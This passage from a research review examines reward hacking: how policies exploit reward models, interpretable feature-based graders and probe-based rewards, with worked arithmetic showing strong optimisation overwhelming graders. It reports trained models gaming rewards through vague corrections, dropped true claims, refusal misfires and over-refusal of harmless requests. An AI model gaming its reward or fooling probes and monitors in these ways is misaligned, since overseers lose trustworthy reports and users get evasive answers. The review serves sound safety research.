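| Renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

The best-matched models did best, but the worst-matched models beat those in the middle. The same pattern appeared in few-shot learning, where a model learns new categories from a few examples.

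Sucholutsky and Griffiths had predicted this U shape for few-shot learning. They imagine a teacher who describes a new object to a student by answering questions such as "is it closer to a cat than to a car?" If the student's similarities would reverse a share ε of the answers, each answer carries

1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of usable information. This is 1 bit when the two always agree, 0.53 when they disagree on a tenth of the questions, and nothing when they disagree on half. When they disagree on nine tenths, it is 0.53 again, because a student who knows that most answers are reversed can reverse them back.

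The theory may not explain why the worst-matched models did well. A model whose similarities were unrelated to people's would disagree with them on about half the questions, which is the bottom of the U. Only a model whose similarities were systematically opposite to people's would benefit from a low match. The researchers measured the U around the average model rather than around the point of half disagreement. The BEiT family of models consistently combined a very low match with good few-shot learning, so its design may account for part of the result.

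The benefit of a high match is also less certain than the table suggests, because nobody retrained these models. Pretraining on more pictures, for example, improved both the match with people and few-shot learning. After the researchers controlled for accuracy on ordinary pictures, the correlation between a model's distance from the average match and its accuracy on the three tests was only 0.17 to 0.24. The link with few-shot learning was weaker when the new categories were clothing, and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look nothing like the pictures used for the similarity judgments.

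### Retraining on simulated judgments

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) retrained vision models to address a specific fault. Vision models usually handle close comparisons well, such as those between breeds of dog, but broad ones badly. One standard model placed lizards near plants and fruit because of their texture, colour or background.

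Correcting this takes far more human judgments than anyone has collected, so the researchers built a model to simulate them, in three steps:

1. They fitted a transformation like W to a large vision model, using the THINGS choices. They also fitted it to people's uncertainty, so that a triplet on which people split evenly gave nearly even probabilities. This "teacher" agreed with people on 61.7% of triplets, against a ceiling of about 67%.
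2. They grouped the ImageNet photographs by the teacher's similarities, then drew triplets with two pictures from one group and one from another. The teacher gave a probability for each possible pair.
3. They retrained other vision models, the "students", to give the same probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original parameters.

The researchers tested the original and retrained models on new odd-one-out judgments from 473 people. On broad comparisons, the original models agreed with the majority choice between 36% and 57% of the time, where guessing gives 33%. The retrained models all scored between 66% and 69%. A typical participant agreed with the majority of the others 62% of the time, so the retrained models were better at predicting the majority choice. Retraining also moved lizards closer to other animals in the models' representations.

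Retraining also helped with tasks unrelated to similarity. Given one labelled example of each category, the students classified pictures better than before in 32 of 40 cases. Accuracy on the difficult photographs rose for every model, by up to 9.5 percentage points. These comparisons are better evidence than the survey of 491 models because they compare each network before and after retraining. Some of the gain could still come from what the teacher learned about pictures in general rather than from the human judgments.

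Google DeepMind (2025), announcing the study's publication in *Nature*, called it a step towards more trustworthy AI. The result relevant to reward hacking is that a network with more human-like similarities made fewer mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. However, the difficult photographs were natural ones that happened to fool earlier models, and nobody searched for pictures that would fool the retrained models.

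### Prototypes and graded typicality

The work on language models starts from prototype theory in psychology, which holds that people represent a concept by its central cases, or prototypes, and judge a new case by its similarity to them. Membership is therefore a matter of degree. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, and forging a will is a more typical case of dishonesty than praising a bad haircut.

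The theory could explain why people recognise a harmful request even when it is put in unfamiliar words, since it still closely resembles a central case of harm. A model that has only learned which answers to give to familiar wordings may miss the resemblance. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as a Reflection of Human Cognition* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on moral judgment that used slightly reworded versions of 30 scenarios from earlier research. After the rewording, language models' ratings matched people's significantly less well, though the size of the drop varied by model.

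Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, examined the internal categories of 23 language models. The models often failed to separate opposed moral categories, and often failed to preserve typicality within a category. Larger models and models with more of the usual safety training had the same problems.

Other researchers have found more moral structure. Moral Foundations Theory divides morality into concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) describes a linear probe for each of six such concerns. The probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, so they were related but far from identical. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports partly separate moral concepts in two smaller models.

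These findings can be compatible because, as with CKA, a small feature hardly affects overall similarity even if a probe can read it. Suppose "stealing sweets" has the activation (10, −1) and "buying sweets" has (10, 1), where the first entry encodes the topic and the second encodes right and wrong. A probe that reads the second entry separates them, but their cosine similarity is 0.98. The model encodes the moral difference but still groups the two actions by topic.

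### The same annotations, two kinds of training

Li and colleagues developed a method called representational similarity optimisation to change this grouping. It trains the model's internal representations to match the categories in people's moral judgments, without scoring the model's answers.

A simple target of this kind would be the squared difference between the model's and people's similarity scores, summed over all pairs. In the earlier example with three actions, the squared difference is 0.04 for returning a wallet and lying, and 0.01 for each of the other two pairs, so training would mostly push the model's representations of returning a wallet and lying apart. The target would not specify what the model should write when a user asks about either action.

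Li and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training on answers, using the same 251,334 moral annotations for both. Ordinary training taught the models to state the intended judgments but left their internal categories largely unchanged. It also made them more vulnerable to hostile prompts, which disguise a harmful request so that the model will comply. Their method, which retrains the categories, improved the stated judgments less, but it consistently made models of different sizes more resistant to hostile prompts, across several benchmarks and kinds of attack.

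Both methods used the same annotations, so the difference between the two groups of models can't be explained by one group having more moral information. The models whose stated views improved most became easier to misuse, which is a reason to be cautious about judging safety training by a model's stated views.

An earlier paper from the same group reports a similar result. In *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models*, Li, Teng and Wang (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to isolate moral features in Qwen3-8B, then changed the relationships between those features to match human judgments. On Flames, a separate benchmark of hostile prompts, the altered model won 75% of pairwise comparisons. This figure is how often its answers were preferred, not how often they were safe.

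It is less clear that human-like typicality is responsible for the improvement, because a cruder method also works. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) describes training that pulls harmful and harmless representations apart, concentrating on the cases that are hardest to separate. This training improved resistance to attacks on both the prompt and the model's internal activations, without reducing ordinary performance. Separating the two categories may therefore be enough. Researchers could test this by shuffling the typicality ratings within each category. If training on the shuffled ratings protected the model equally well, the finer human structure would be unnecessary.

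Ordinary training can also change a model internally while leaving its categories unchanged. *Decoded but Unused*, by Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz, studied how the framing of an event changes a model's moral verdict. The pretrained model already encoded the framing, but this representation affected its verdict only after instruction tuning. A comparison of similarities could easily miss this change in how the model used the information.

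### Whose moral categories

The March paper built its human categories from Social-Chemistry-101, a dataset of rules about everyday conduct that crowd workers wrote and labelled in English. The paper used about 251,000 moral vectors, so the 251,334 annotations in the later study probably come from the same dataset. A model retrained on these annotations learns which wrongs the crowd workers considered typical, and another population might consider different ones typical.

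*The Straight and Narrow* (2026) finds that moral representations in English and Chinese partly overlap. Retraining on English judgments could therefore bring the Chinese representations closer to English-speaking norms, even if nobody intended it. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* suggests that models' existing moral structure reflects the statistics of their training text, so choosing not to retrain a model isn't neutral either.

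This problem is harder to correct in a similarity target than in a written policy. A critic can read a rule against flattery and object to it, but would have to analyze the whole dataset to object to where 251,334 annotations place flattery relative to lying. Muttenthaler and colleagues raise a related concern about their vision models. They note that a perfect match with human judgment may not be desirable, because human judgment contains flaws and contradictions.

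### Hostile prompts and training pressure

Hostile prompting is a search for inputs that make a fixed model behave badly. Reward hacking also comes from a search, in which training finds behaviour that a fixed score overrates and changes the model to produce more of it. Both searches find unusual cases where a learned feature no longer matches the human concept, so resistance to one is some evidence of resistance to the other.

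The evidence is most relevant when the retrained model acts as the grader. The policy then acts like the hostile user, since it produces outputs until some fool the grader. A grader that recognises disguised harm should be harder to fool in this way.

But training can search much harder than most users. Suppose better categories reduce the share of answers that fool a grader from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. For a user who tries ten times, the chance of at least one success falls from about 10% to 1%. Now suppose a policy trains against the same grader, that each fooling answer scores one point more than the others, and that the others all score the same. The formula for the ideal policy gives these shares of fooling answers:

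| | Before training | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original grader | 1% | 2.7% | 99.6% |
| Improved grader | 0.1% | 0.27% | 95.7% |

The improved grader keeps its tenfold advantage under weak optimisation, but under strong optimisation almost every answer exploits whichever grader is used. Better categories would protect against strong optimisation only if they removed nearly all the exploitable answers or reduced the extra reward those answers earn.

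The evidence is even weaker if the retrained model is the policy, because reinforcement learning can change the categories that were supposed to protect it. Li and colleagues measured resistance to hostile prompts, which leave the model's parameters unchanged. They did not test whether the new categories survive further training on a flawed reward.

A model that complies with a disguised request may have failed to recognise the harm, and better categories can correct that, but the agents in BAITBENCH had mostly recognised the problem already. Everyday moral rules may also not cover the relevant actions, such as deleting a failing test. In vision, the benefits of matching humans shrank as the pictures became less like those used to measure the match.

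## Reward models that score through named features

Better categories are most useful in a grader, but an ordinary reward model doesn't show which categories it uses. It multiplies the thousands of entries in its last activation by fixed weights and adds up the results. People can't interpret most of those entries, so a developer can't tell whether a high score came from sound reasoning or a confident tone. Several research groups have therefore built reward models whose score is a sum over named features, so that a person can see and change what earns the reward.

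### How SARM computes a score

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe SARM, a reward model built from Llama 3 with a sparse autoencoder inside it. They first trained the autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of Llama 3, using 50 million sequences of web text. They took only the activation at the last token of each sentence, usually a punctuation mark, because they wanted features that describe whole sentences rather than single words. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the autoencoder has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at once.

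They then discarded the layers above the middle and attached a list of weights to the autoencoder's encoder, the half that computes how strong each feature is. The reward is

r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_M w_M,

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i at the end of the answer and wᵢ is its weight. The researchers fitted the weights to 80,000 preference pairs, as for an ordinary reward model. They froze the encoder but kept training the layers below it, so a feature could come to respond to different text. GPT-4o named the features after this training, from passages that activated them, so the names describe the finished model.

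The table uses three of SARM's real features and weights, but the strengths are invented. In this example, a user has asked for help breaking into someone's email account.

| Feature | Weight (ten-thousandths) | Strength in an answer with working code | Strength in a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +8.01 | 5 | 0 |
| Ethical considerations | +7.06 | 0 | 2 |
| Harmful actions and advice | −8.77 | 2 | 0 |

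The code scores 5 × 8.01 − 2 × 8.77 = 22.51 and the refusal scores 2 × 7.06 = 14.12, so the reward model ranks the code higher. If a developer doubles the weight on harmful advice to −17.54, the code drops to 4.97 and the refusal stays at 14.12. This single edit requires no new preference data. But a policy could raise the code's score again by making the code more technical. If the programming feature rises from 5 to 6.2, the code scores 14.58, slightly more than the refusal.

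Zhang and colleagues tried such an edit by multiplying the weight of the feature most closely associated with safe answers by a constant. They found the feature with a method from SAFER, an earlier study of safety features in reward models by some of the same researchers. After the edit, the scores of good answers to safety prompts rose and other scores hardly changed. The rise follows from the arithmetic, but the stability of the other scores is evidence that the feature is fairly specific.

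The feature names are less precise than they appear. The passages that activate "derogatory and offensive" include a mild joke about a bartender and some sausages. Those that activate "ethical considerations" include "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask," so a policy trained on SARM's score might score slightly higher by ending every answer that way.

The version of SARM built from the 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, which tests whether reward models score good answers above bad ones. GPT-4.1 scored 72.3 and Skywork-Llama-8B, a strong open reward model, scored 71.8. Two smaller versions of SARM scored 64.2 and 62.5, below every other model in the comparison. Scoring through readable features can therefore be competitive, though not at every size. When the researchers replaced the trained encoder with a random layer of the same size, the score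 fell from 73.6 to 68.4, so the learned features contribute to performance.

All of these tests use existing answers. The paper's main experiments do not train a policy against SARM, so they do not show whether its score resists exploitation.

### Letting training discard the suspect factors

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, try to stop a reward model from learning to reward superficial properties at all. Their model, BNRM, also multiplies the strength of each factor by a weight and adds up the results. But neither the strengths nor the weights can be negative, and a penalty during training pushes both towards zero unless they help to explain people's choices. This is meant to leave almost no weight on a property such as length, which only happens to accompany good answers. BNRM also learns a range of plausible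 values for each strength and weight, which should make it less confident about factors with little support.

In this design, the penalty determines which factors fade, without anyone choosing suspect ones. GPT-5 then names some of the most heavily weighted factors that remain. One of these, factor 343, responds strongly to a refusal to explain how to blow up a balloon. GPT-5 named it "Safety Misfire / Low-Quality Reply", but it still raises the score, because no factor can lower it. Another table in the paper lists the same factor under safety refusals and polite alternative suggestions, which seem like things developers would want. Someone auditing the score would reach opposite conclusions depending on which label they read.

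Duan and colleagues tested BNRM under increasing optimization pressure by selecting its highest-scoring answer from larger and larger sets of candidates, up to 405. They used a separate reward model in place of human judgment. As the sets grew, an ordinary reward model scored its own picks higher and higher, but on the stronger of two base models, those picks scored worst on the separate model. BNRM's picks continued to score well on it.

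This is the most direct evidence in the paper, but the results appear only as curves. The stand-in's name suggests that it learned from the same preference data as the models it was judging, so they may share errors. Picking the best of 405 answers also applies less optimization pressure than a long run of reinforcement learning can.

BNRM reduced the reward for length. On a set of pairs in which the worse answer is longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.488 to 0.123. But accuracy on these pairs rose only from 33.6% to 36.3%, still below the 50% expected by chance. BNRM still usually scored the worse answer higher, perhaps because of its formatting.

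The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train two language models with BNRM as the reward model. They report average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 percentage points on eight standard tests, but their averages for the starting models do not match the individual results. Recalculated from those results, the gains are about 7.5 and 0.2 points, and a trivia test and a reading test account for nearly all of the larger gain. These tests measure ability more than exploitation of the reward model. In a blind comparison of 50 pairs of answers, two experts preferred one of the trained models 51% of the time and its starting model 31% of the time. The experts did not see answers from a model trained with an ordinary reward model, so the comparison can't show that BNRM's structure caused the preference.

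### Reconstructing a reward from a policy's behaviour

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) start with a policy that has already learned to exploit its reward. They work out which reward would explain its behaviour by using the formula for the ideal policy in reverse. With β at 1, an answer that training made three times as likely must have a reward about 1.1 points higher (the natural logarithm of 3) than an answer whose probability stayed the same.

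The method needs only samples from the two models. For each prompt, the researchers mix one answer from the trained policy with four from the starting model, then train a network to identify the trained policy's answer. If the network gives answer i a score of R(i), its predicted probability that i is the right choice is

e^R(i) / (sum of e^R(j) over all five answers).

To do this well, the network has to score answers by how much more likely training made them. The researchers checked the method on policies trained with five known reward models. The reconstructed scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the real ones.

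A sparse autoencoder then splits the reconstructed score into contributions from features. To find the suspect ones, the researchers supply examples of the exploitation, typically 100 to 500, and calculate for each feature

H = (average contribution on the examples − usual average) / usual standard deviation.

The method flags a feature if its H is above 2 and its average contribution on the examples is positive. Suppose a feature for padding usually contributes 0.1 points, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but contributes 0.6 on the examples. Its H is 2.5, so the method flags it. A feature for helpfulness that contributes 1.2 points instead of its usual 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5, has an H of only 0.4, so the method keeps it even though it contributes more than the padding feature.

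People therefore decide what counts as exploitation when they choose the examples, and the threshold then determines which features are listed. For a policy that wrote overlong answers, the list had 22 features, which GPT-4o's labels described as elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padding. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that requiring examples limits the method's use on kinds of exploitation nobody has anticipated.

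They then retrained the policies in several ways. The table's first two results columns come from a setting with a known true reward, and the last column comes from a policy that had become too cautious.

| Training | True score | Proxy score minus true score | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original proxy | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| Proxy with a penalty on drift | 3.78 | 1.42 | 18.2% |
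| Reconstructed reward without the suspect features | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% |
| Reconstructed reward with a penalty on the suspect features | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% |

Penalising the suspect features worked best on all three measures. The cautious policy also refused slightly more of the harmful requests (91.2%, up from 89.8%), so it had not simply become more compliant. The improvements on the three measures are large, but the paper does not report how they change as optimisation pressure increases.

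### Averaging out a suspect feature

Some reward models score every step of a mathematical solution, so a search procedure can extend several partial solutions and keep the highest-scoring ones. In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) show such a model giving a score of 0.973 to a step that requires x to be both at least 5 and at most −5. They suspect that these models reward stylistic features that often accompany correct steps.

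Their method trains a sparse autoencoder on each layer of the reward model. People label steps as either wrong but high-scoring, or normal, and a statistical test picks out the features whose average strength differs most between the two groups. To score a new step, the method sets a suspect feature to each of its usual values in turn, runs the rest of the reward model each time, and takes an average:

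adjusted score = Σ P(z) × (score with the feature set to z),

where P(z) is how often the feature has the value z.

Suppose a stylistic feature is present in 30% of steps. A wrong step that has it scores 0.9, but would score 0.4 without it. A correct step that lacks it scores 0.7, but would score 0.95 with it. The reward model therefore scores the wrong step higher. The adjusted scores weight the score with the feature by 0.3 and the score without it by 0.7. The wrong step gets 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55 and the correct step gets 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.775, so the correct step now ranks higher.

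When the search kept four partial solutions at each step, the adjustment raised average accuracy from 57.3% to 60.2% on the competition problems in MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on the school problems in GSM8K. Adjusting random features had almost no effect on the scores, so the choice of features matters. The gains were nearly the same when the search kept only two. Two and four are too close together to show what happens as optimization pressure rises, and the researchers did not train a policy on the adjusted scores.

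The choice of features depends on the hand labels, and some of these look unreliable. The appendix gives two further examples of supposed reward hacking, but both are correct solutions. In one, the text describes a sign error that changes the answer from −256 to 256, but the printed solution has the right sign throughout and ends with −256. The statistical test compares wrong steps that scored well with all other steps, so it could also pick out a feature that responds to the error itself, and averaging out that feature would remove useful information.

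### Measuring what a reward model rewards

Developers can also test a reward model without looking inside it. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, use regression to estimate how many points each property of a text is worth, which they call the property's feature imprint. They took 160,800 pairs of conversations from a public dataset of human preferences and had GPT-4 Turbo label each conversation for 19 properties. Two were intended, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17, such as eloquence, were unintended. They then fitted the equation

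reward = prompt effect + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₁₉x₁₉ + error,

where each x is 1 if the text has the property and 0 if not. Each β is an imprint, the change in reward when a text has that property and the others stay the same. (It is unrelated to the β that sets the price of drift.)

The researchers compared two versions of a small open reward model, one of which had also been trained on these preferences. This additional training raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. All else being equal, the earlier version would score an eloquent harmful answer 2.25 points above a plain harmless one, while the later version would score it 1.28 points below.

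Even after training, the reward model disagreed with the human choice on 26% of the pairs, including 8% that the earlier version had ranked correctly. Some of these disagreements may reflect ambiguous data, since GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice on only 34% of the pairs that both versions ranked wrongly.

The regression covers only the listed properties and measures their value in existing text. A property with a modest effect can still be the easiest for a policy to increase.

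### Contribution and cause

Treating the largest listed contribution to a score as the reason for that score assumes that contribution reflects causal importance. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) tested a similar assumption about the components of two open reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. Each model has 32 layers with two components per layer, and each component adds to the final activation. A component's apparent contribution is the part of the score that comes directly from what it adds. To measure a component's causal importance, Nadaf ran the model on a preferred answer, replaced that component's activations with those from the rejected answer, and recorded how much the score changed.

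Apparent contribution did not predict causal importance. The mean rank correlation between the two was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. On one pair of answers, a component in Skywork's last layer had the largest apparent contribution, 5.60 points, but replacing it had almost no effect. Replacing the corresponding component in the first layer changed the score by 30.31 points.

For example, suppose an early component detects an insult but adds nothing to the score directly, and two later components each read its output and subtract 3 points. The apparent contributions are 0, −3 and −3, yet removing the early component raises the score by 6. If a fourth component subtracts 3 points whenever one of the later two is missing, removing that one doesn't change the score.

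The evidence is thin, because Nadaf measured these correlations on only one pair of answers for each of three qualities in each model. The experiment also examined components of ordinary reward models, not named features, so the result applies to SARM only by analogy. Nadaf lists a version with sparse autoencoder features as future work.

The analogy is also incomplete because a feature's contribution to the score doesn't show which property of the text activated the feature, or how the score would change if a policy wrote something else. SARM's features feed straight into the final sum, so deleting one feature's term changes the score by exactly its contribution, as with the factors in BNRM and the features in IR³. But deleting an insult from the text might weaken SARM's "derogatory" feature, and it would also change other features. Some that had narrowly missed the top 192 might become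 active.

Another of Nadaf's experiments gives reason to doubt the features' names too. Nadaf estimated a direction in Skywork's activations for each of six concepts, then added the directions one at a time. Adding "confidence" raised the score by 0.77 points per unit, and adding "hedging", roughly its opposite, raised it by 0.71. The two directions probably share something that neither name describes. When Nadaf gave Skywork actual texts, it scored the more confident versions lower, although this test used only two pairs of texts.

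A readable score therefore helps developers guess what a policy might exploit, but they should test those guesses by editing the text. If SARM's weights appear to reward ethical language, developers can add a stock ethical sentence to a bad answer and see whether its score rises. When Revel and colleagues ran this kind of test by rewriting texts in a more positive tone, the reward model became more likely to disagree with people's choices.

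## Rewarding factual answers with the model's own features

A developer can also take the reward from features of the model being trained instead of using a separate reward model. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire did this to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Checking such a statement takes a web search, which costs too much when reinforcement learning needs millions of scores. The researchers instead fitted probes to a fixed set of checked statements and used the probes to score the model's output.

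### Following one claim

The policy started as Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. The researchers gave it about 20,000 questions on subjects such as law, medicine and history, and asked for as many names, dates and numbers as possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, picked out the checkable claims in the answers and looked each one up twice on the web. It found 23% of nearly five million claims unsupported, or about 15 per answer.

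The researchers trained four probes to reproduce Gemini's judgments. In one of the paper's examples, the trained policy wrote that the European Commission had blocked Siemens from buying Alstom's railway signalling business in 2005. The Commission actually did so in 2019. The system handles such a claim in four steps:

1. A localisation probe reads the activation at each token and estimates whether the token belongs to the same claim as the one before it. This marks out the statement about Siemens.
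2. A classification probe reads the activations across the whole claim and estimates the probability that it is false. If the estimate is at least 0.7, the system asks the policy to reconsider.
3. The policy decides to keep, retract or correct the claim, and writes a short continuation. Here it retracted the claim, writing that it was not aware of a blocked acquisition in 2005 and that the reader should check the source.
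4. A retraction probe estimates the probability that the retraction deals with the error. If the policy had offered a new date, a separate correction probe would have scored it.

During training, the probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the policy's repair, so the policy can raise its score only by changing what it writes. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with two of Goodfire's leaders, calls the frozen copy the key trick.

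The original reward probes still worked on the trained policy's activations, probably because those activations had never affected the reward. When the researchers used the probes to choose among 32 repairs, the success rate was almost the same whether they applied the probes to the policy or to the frozen copy.

A model can represent a claim as doubtful and still make it. Prasad and colleagues suggest in a post about the work that earlier training may have rewarded fluent, confident answers, or that the model may not clearly identify whether the task calls for facts or invention. The mechanisms it uses to check facts may also have little connection to those it uses to produce them.

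### Where the 58% comes from

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58% on 999 new questions. The table shows the drop in false claims per answer, averaged over three runs.

| Version | False claims per answer | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| Trained policy on its own | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained policy with repairs inserted into its answers | 9.6 | 45% |
| The same, not counting claims that the repairs resolved | 7.4 | 58% |

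The policy itself accounts for 10 percentage points of the improvement. This gain in ordinary answers is a side effect, because the reward graded only repairs. Another 35 points come from inserting each repair right after the false claim and letting the policy continue. A policy that has just corrected itself avoids building on the mistake, and may become more careful in general. The repairs account for the last 13 points, after subtracting the true claims they damaged.

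Much of the drop in hallucinations doesn't require training on the probes. When the researchers gave the original Gemma the same monitoring and inserted its repairs, hallucinations fell by about 31%. Training raised the reduction to about 57%, and best-of-32 selection added roughly one more percentage point. In best-of-32 selection, the policy writes 32 repairs for each flagged claim, finds the most common action among them, and uses the repair of that type with the highest probe score. Selection mostly replaced retractions with successful corrections, which rose from 18% to 22% of the false claims the system caught.

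Selecting repairs helped the original Gemma much more. The table gives the share of caught false claims that Gemma successfully corrected or retracted when repairs were selected using either the probes or its own written grades.

| Repairs to choose from | Chosen by probes | Chosen by Gemma's written grades |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 4 | 24% | 20% |
| 32 | 31% | 22% |
| 256 | 34% | 22% |

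Gemma's activations therefore contain information about a repair's quality that is missing from the grades Gemma gives. The success rate also keeps rising as selection becomes stronger, with no sign of the peak and fall that a badly flawed proxy would produce. But selection is a milder test than a long training run, as it was for the BNRM reward model.

Using probes also saved money. Prasad and colleagues estimate that grading the repairs with Gemini and web search would have cost $344,064 over the first 300 steps of training, while the probes and other checks cost $3,818 in computing time, about 90 times less. This comparison leaves out the roughly 660,000 repairs that Gemini graded to provide labels for training the reward probes, which would cost around $23,000 at the same price per request. With that cost included, the probe method is about 13 times cheaper on a first run, although developers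 could reuse the probes.

On ten standard tests, the trained policy scored about the same as the original. The largest change was a fall from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. These results can't rule out damage to the model's mathematical ability, because the original model scored only 23.3 on the MATH test when the researchers ran it, compared with 83.8 in Google's own report. The researchers suggest that differences in prompting or in reading the answers may explain the gap.

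### Why simple probes might be harder to exploit

Prasad and colleagues argue that a large reward model can fit a limited set of labels in many ways, some of which will give bad scores to unfamiliar text. A simple probe can express far fewer rules, and so fewer wrong ones. It also starts from features the model learned in pretraining, so it should need fewer examples to find a good rule.

These probes are simple only in comparison with Gemma. Judging by its published dimensions, the correction probe has about eight million weights, less than a thousandth as many as Gemma. It uses attention, which lets it count some tokens more than others, and the researchers fitted it to 489,000 graded repairs.

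A simple rule can also be wrong in a way that training exploits. The reading c + 0.2s in the earlier worked example is very simple, and it still failed under enough pressure. If successful repairs usually sound specific, a simple probe may reward sounding specific because a single feature captures it.

The paper does not test the argument directly. A direct test would fit a large reward model to the same graded repairs, train a second policy on its scores, and compare how far each policy exploited its reward. In an earlier version of the project, the researchers trained a policy on Gemma's own written grades, and it hallucinated more. But they attribute this to the grades' poor accuracy, so the result is weak evidence about the benefit of simplicity. They also fine-tuned Gemma on the probes' training data, without reinforcement learning. With monitoring and inserted repairs, this reduced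 hallucinations by 39% in a single run, compared with 57% from reinforcement learning with the probes.

Freezing the copy does not correct mistakes that the probes made from the start. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that policies penalised by probes exploited such mistakes first. The LessWrong post *No, detached linear probes won't save us* makes a similar criticism of a related method, arguing that even a probe that misses only one lie in 10,000 leaves errors that a long training run could find.

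The penalty on drift would do little to stop this, because Prasad and colleagues set its weight, β, at only 0.02. Under the formula for the ideal policy, if the probe overrates a repair by 0.2, the odds of the model producing it rather than an equally good repair that is scored correctly would rise about 22,000-fold. Training lasted 360 steps and probably stopped far short of the ideal policy. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning to make good repairs was easier than evading the probes in this case, but accept that this could change with more optimisation.

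The task may also have been unusually favourable. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, another LessWrong post, points out that a model can easily learn to state the facts it knows and admit ignorance about the rest. A policy that can earn a high reward honestly has less to gain from fooling a probe. A coding agent can't earn a high reward honestly on a problem it can't solve, unless its reward also gives credit for admitting failure.

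### Vague repairs and abandoned truths

The reward probes are trained to estimate only whether a repair deals with the false claim, not whether it is readable, relevant or useful. A policy could exploit this by replacing a false detail with something vague and safe.

Prasad and colleagues therefore multiplied the probe's score by separate scores for legibility and substance, which the original Gemma assigns by reading the repair. For example, the policy might correct a false claim that someone completed her research at Berkeley by saying that she completed it "elsewhere". This is true, so the correction probe might give it 0.95, but it scores 1 for legibility and 0 for substance. Multiplying the three scores gives 0, whereas averaging them would give 0.65 and still reward the evasion.

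Under the full rules, an unreadable or overlong repair scores −0.2, and one that mentions the grading process scores 0. A stricter check caps the reward at 0.65 if a correction is less specific than the original claim.

Retractions needed a further rule because they are easier than corrections. In the first 60 steps, successful retractions rose from 13% to 50% of the false claims caught, while successful corrections fell from 4% to 3%. The researchers had anticipated this problem and scored each retraction as

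0.65 × (probe score − λ),

where λ rises whenever retractions make up more than 40% of the valid repairs. (The expression in brackets stays between 0.1 and 0.95.) If λ is 0.3, a retraction with a probe score of 0.9 earns 0.39, while a specific correction with the same probe score earns 0.9. By the end of training, the policy successfully corrected 17% of the caught claims and retracted 36%.

The safeguards did not remove all vague repairs. The paper prints 20 randomly chosen repairs, and Gemini graded seven of them as successful corrections. Most of the seven replace a specific false claim with a more general true one. In one, the policy replaces an invented 2010 study on cancer cells with a statement that numerous studies support the general idea. The instructions for the substance check include a very similar answer as an example to reject.

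The trained policy also almost never kept a true claim that the classification probe had wrongly flagged, whereas the original Gemma did so 37% of the time. This happened because the reward rules gave credit for good corrections and retractions but none for keeping a claim. In one case, the policy interrupted what appears to be an invented story about a contract to point out that no such sculptor exists. This is a small but clear case of reward hacking, caused by the reward rules rather than the probes.

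Sometimes a bad repair spoiled the rest of the answer. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real legal case, the policy corrected a detail and later wrote that it had never heard of the case. It then alternated between discussing the case and retracting what it had just written. About 3% of answers went wrong in this way.

The researchers also checked for a more obvious exploit, avoiding mistakes by saying less. Without inserted repairs, the trained policy made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, almost the same as the original's 63.6. Gemini preferred the trained policy's answers 50.9% of the time, so their general quality doesn't seem to have changed much either.

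### Dependence on Gemini and the monitor

The probes learned to predict Gemini's labels, and Gemini also graded the final results, using the same instructions and search tools. This evaluation can reveal repairs that the probes wrongly accept only if Gemini doesn't wrongly accept them too, and training would favour any mistake the probes had copied from Gemini. The researchers checked more than 500 random examples by hand, but the paper does not give an error rate for them.

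Without the monitoring system, the trained model provides only the 10% reduction. Even with the system running, the classification probe caught only 56% of the false claims, and the policy repaired 58% of those. The headline figure also counts retractions as removed hallucinations, although a retraction doesn't give the reader the right answer.

Prasad and colleagues propose trying the method on flattery and needlessly long code, but their experiments cover only factual claims. The interview on The Cognitive Revolution describes Goodfire's wider programme of using interpretability in training as immature and probably not yet suitable for the most advanced models. Internal features failed as a reward in *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, which used sparse autoencoder features from a model that controls a simulated robot. Selecting actions that scored much higher on this reward did not make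 the robot succeed more often.

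## Penalising an internal sign of cheating

Developers can also use a concept reading to penalise cheating itself. This can work only if a model's activations differ in a consistent way when it cheats, and there is good evidence that they do.

### A readable sign of cheating

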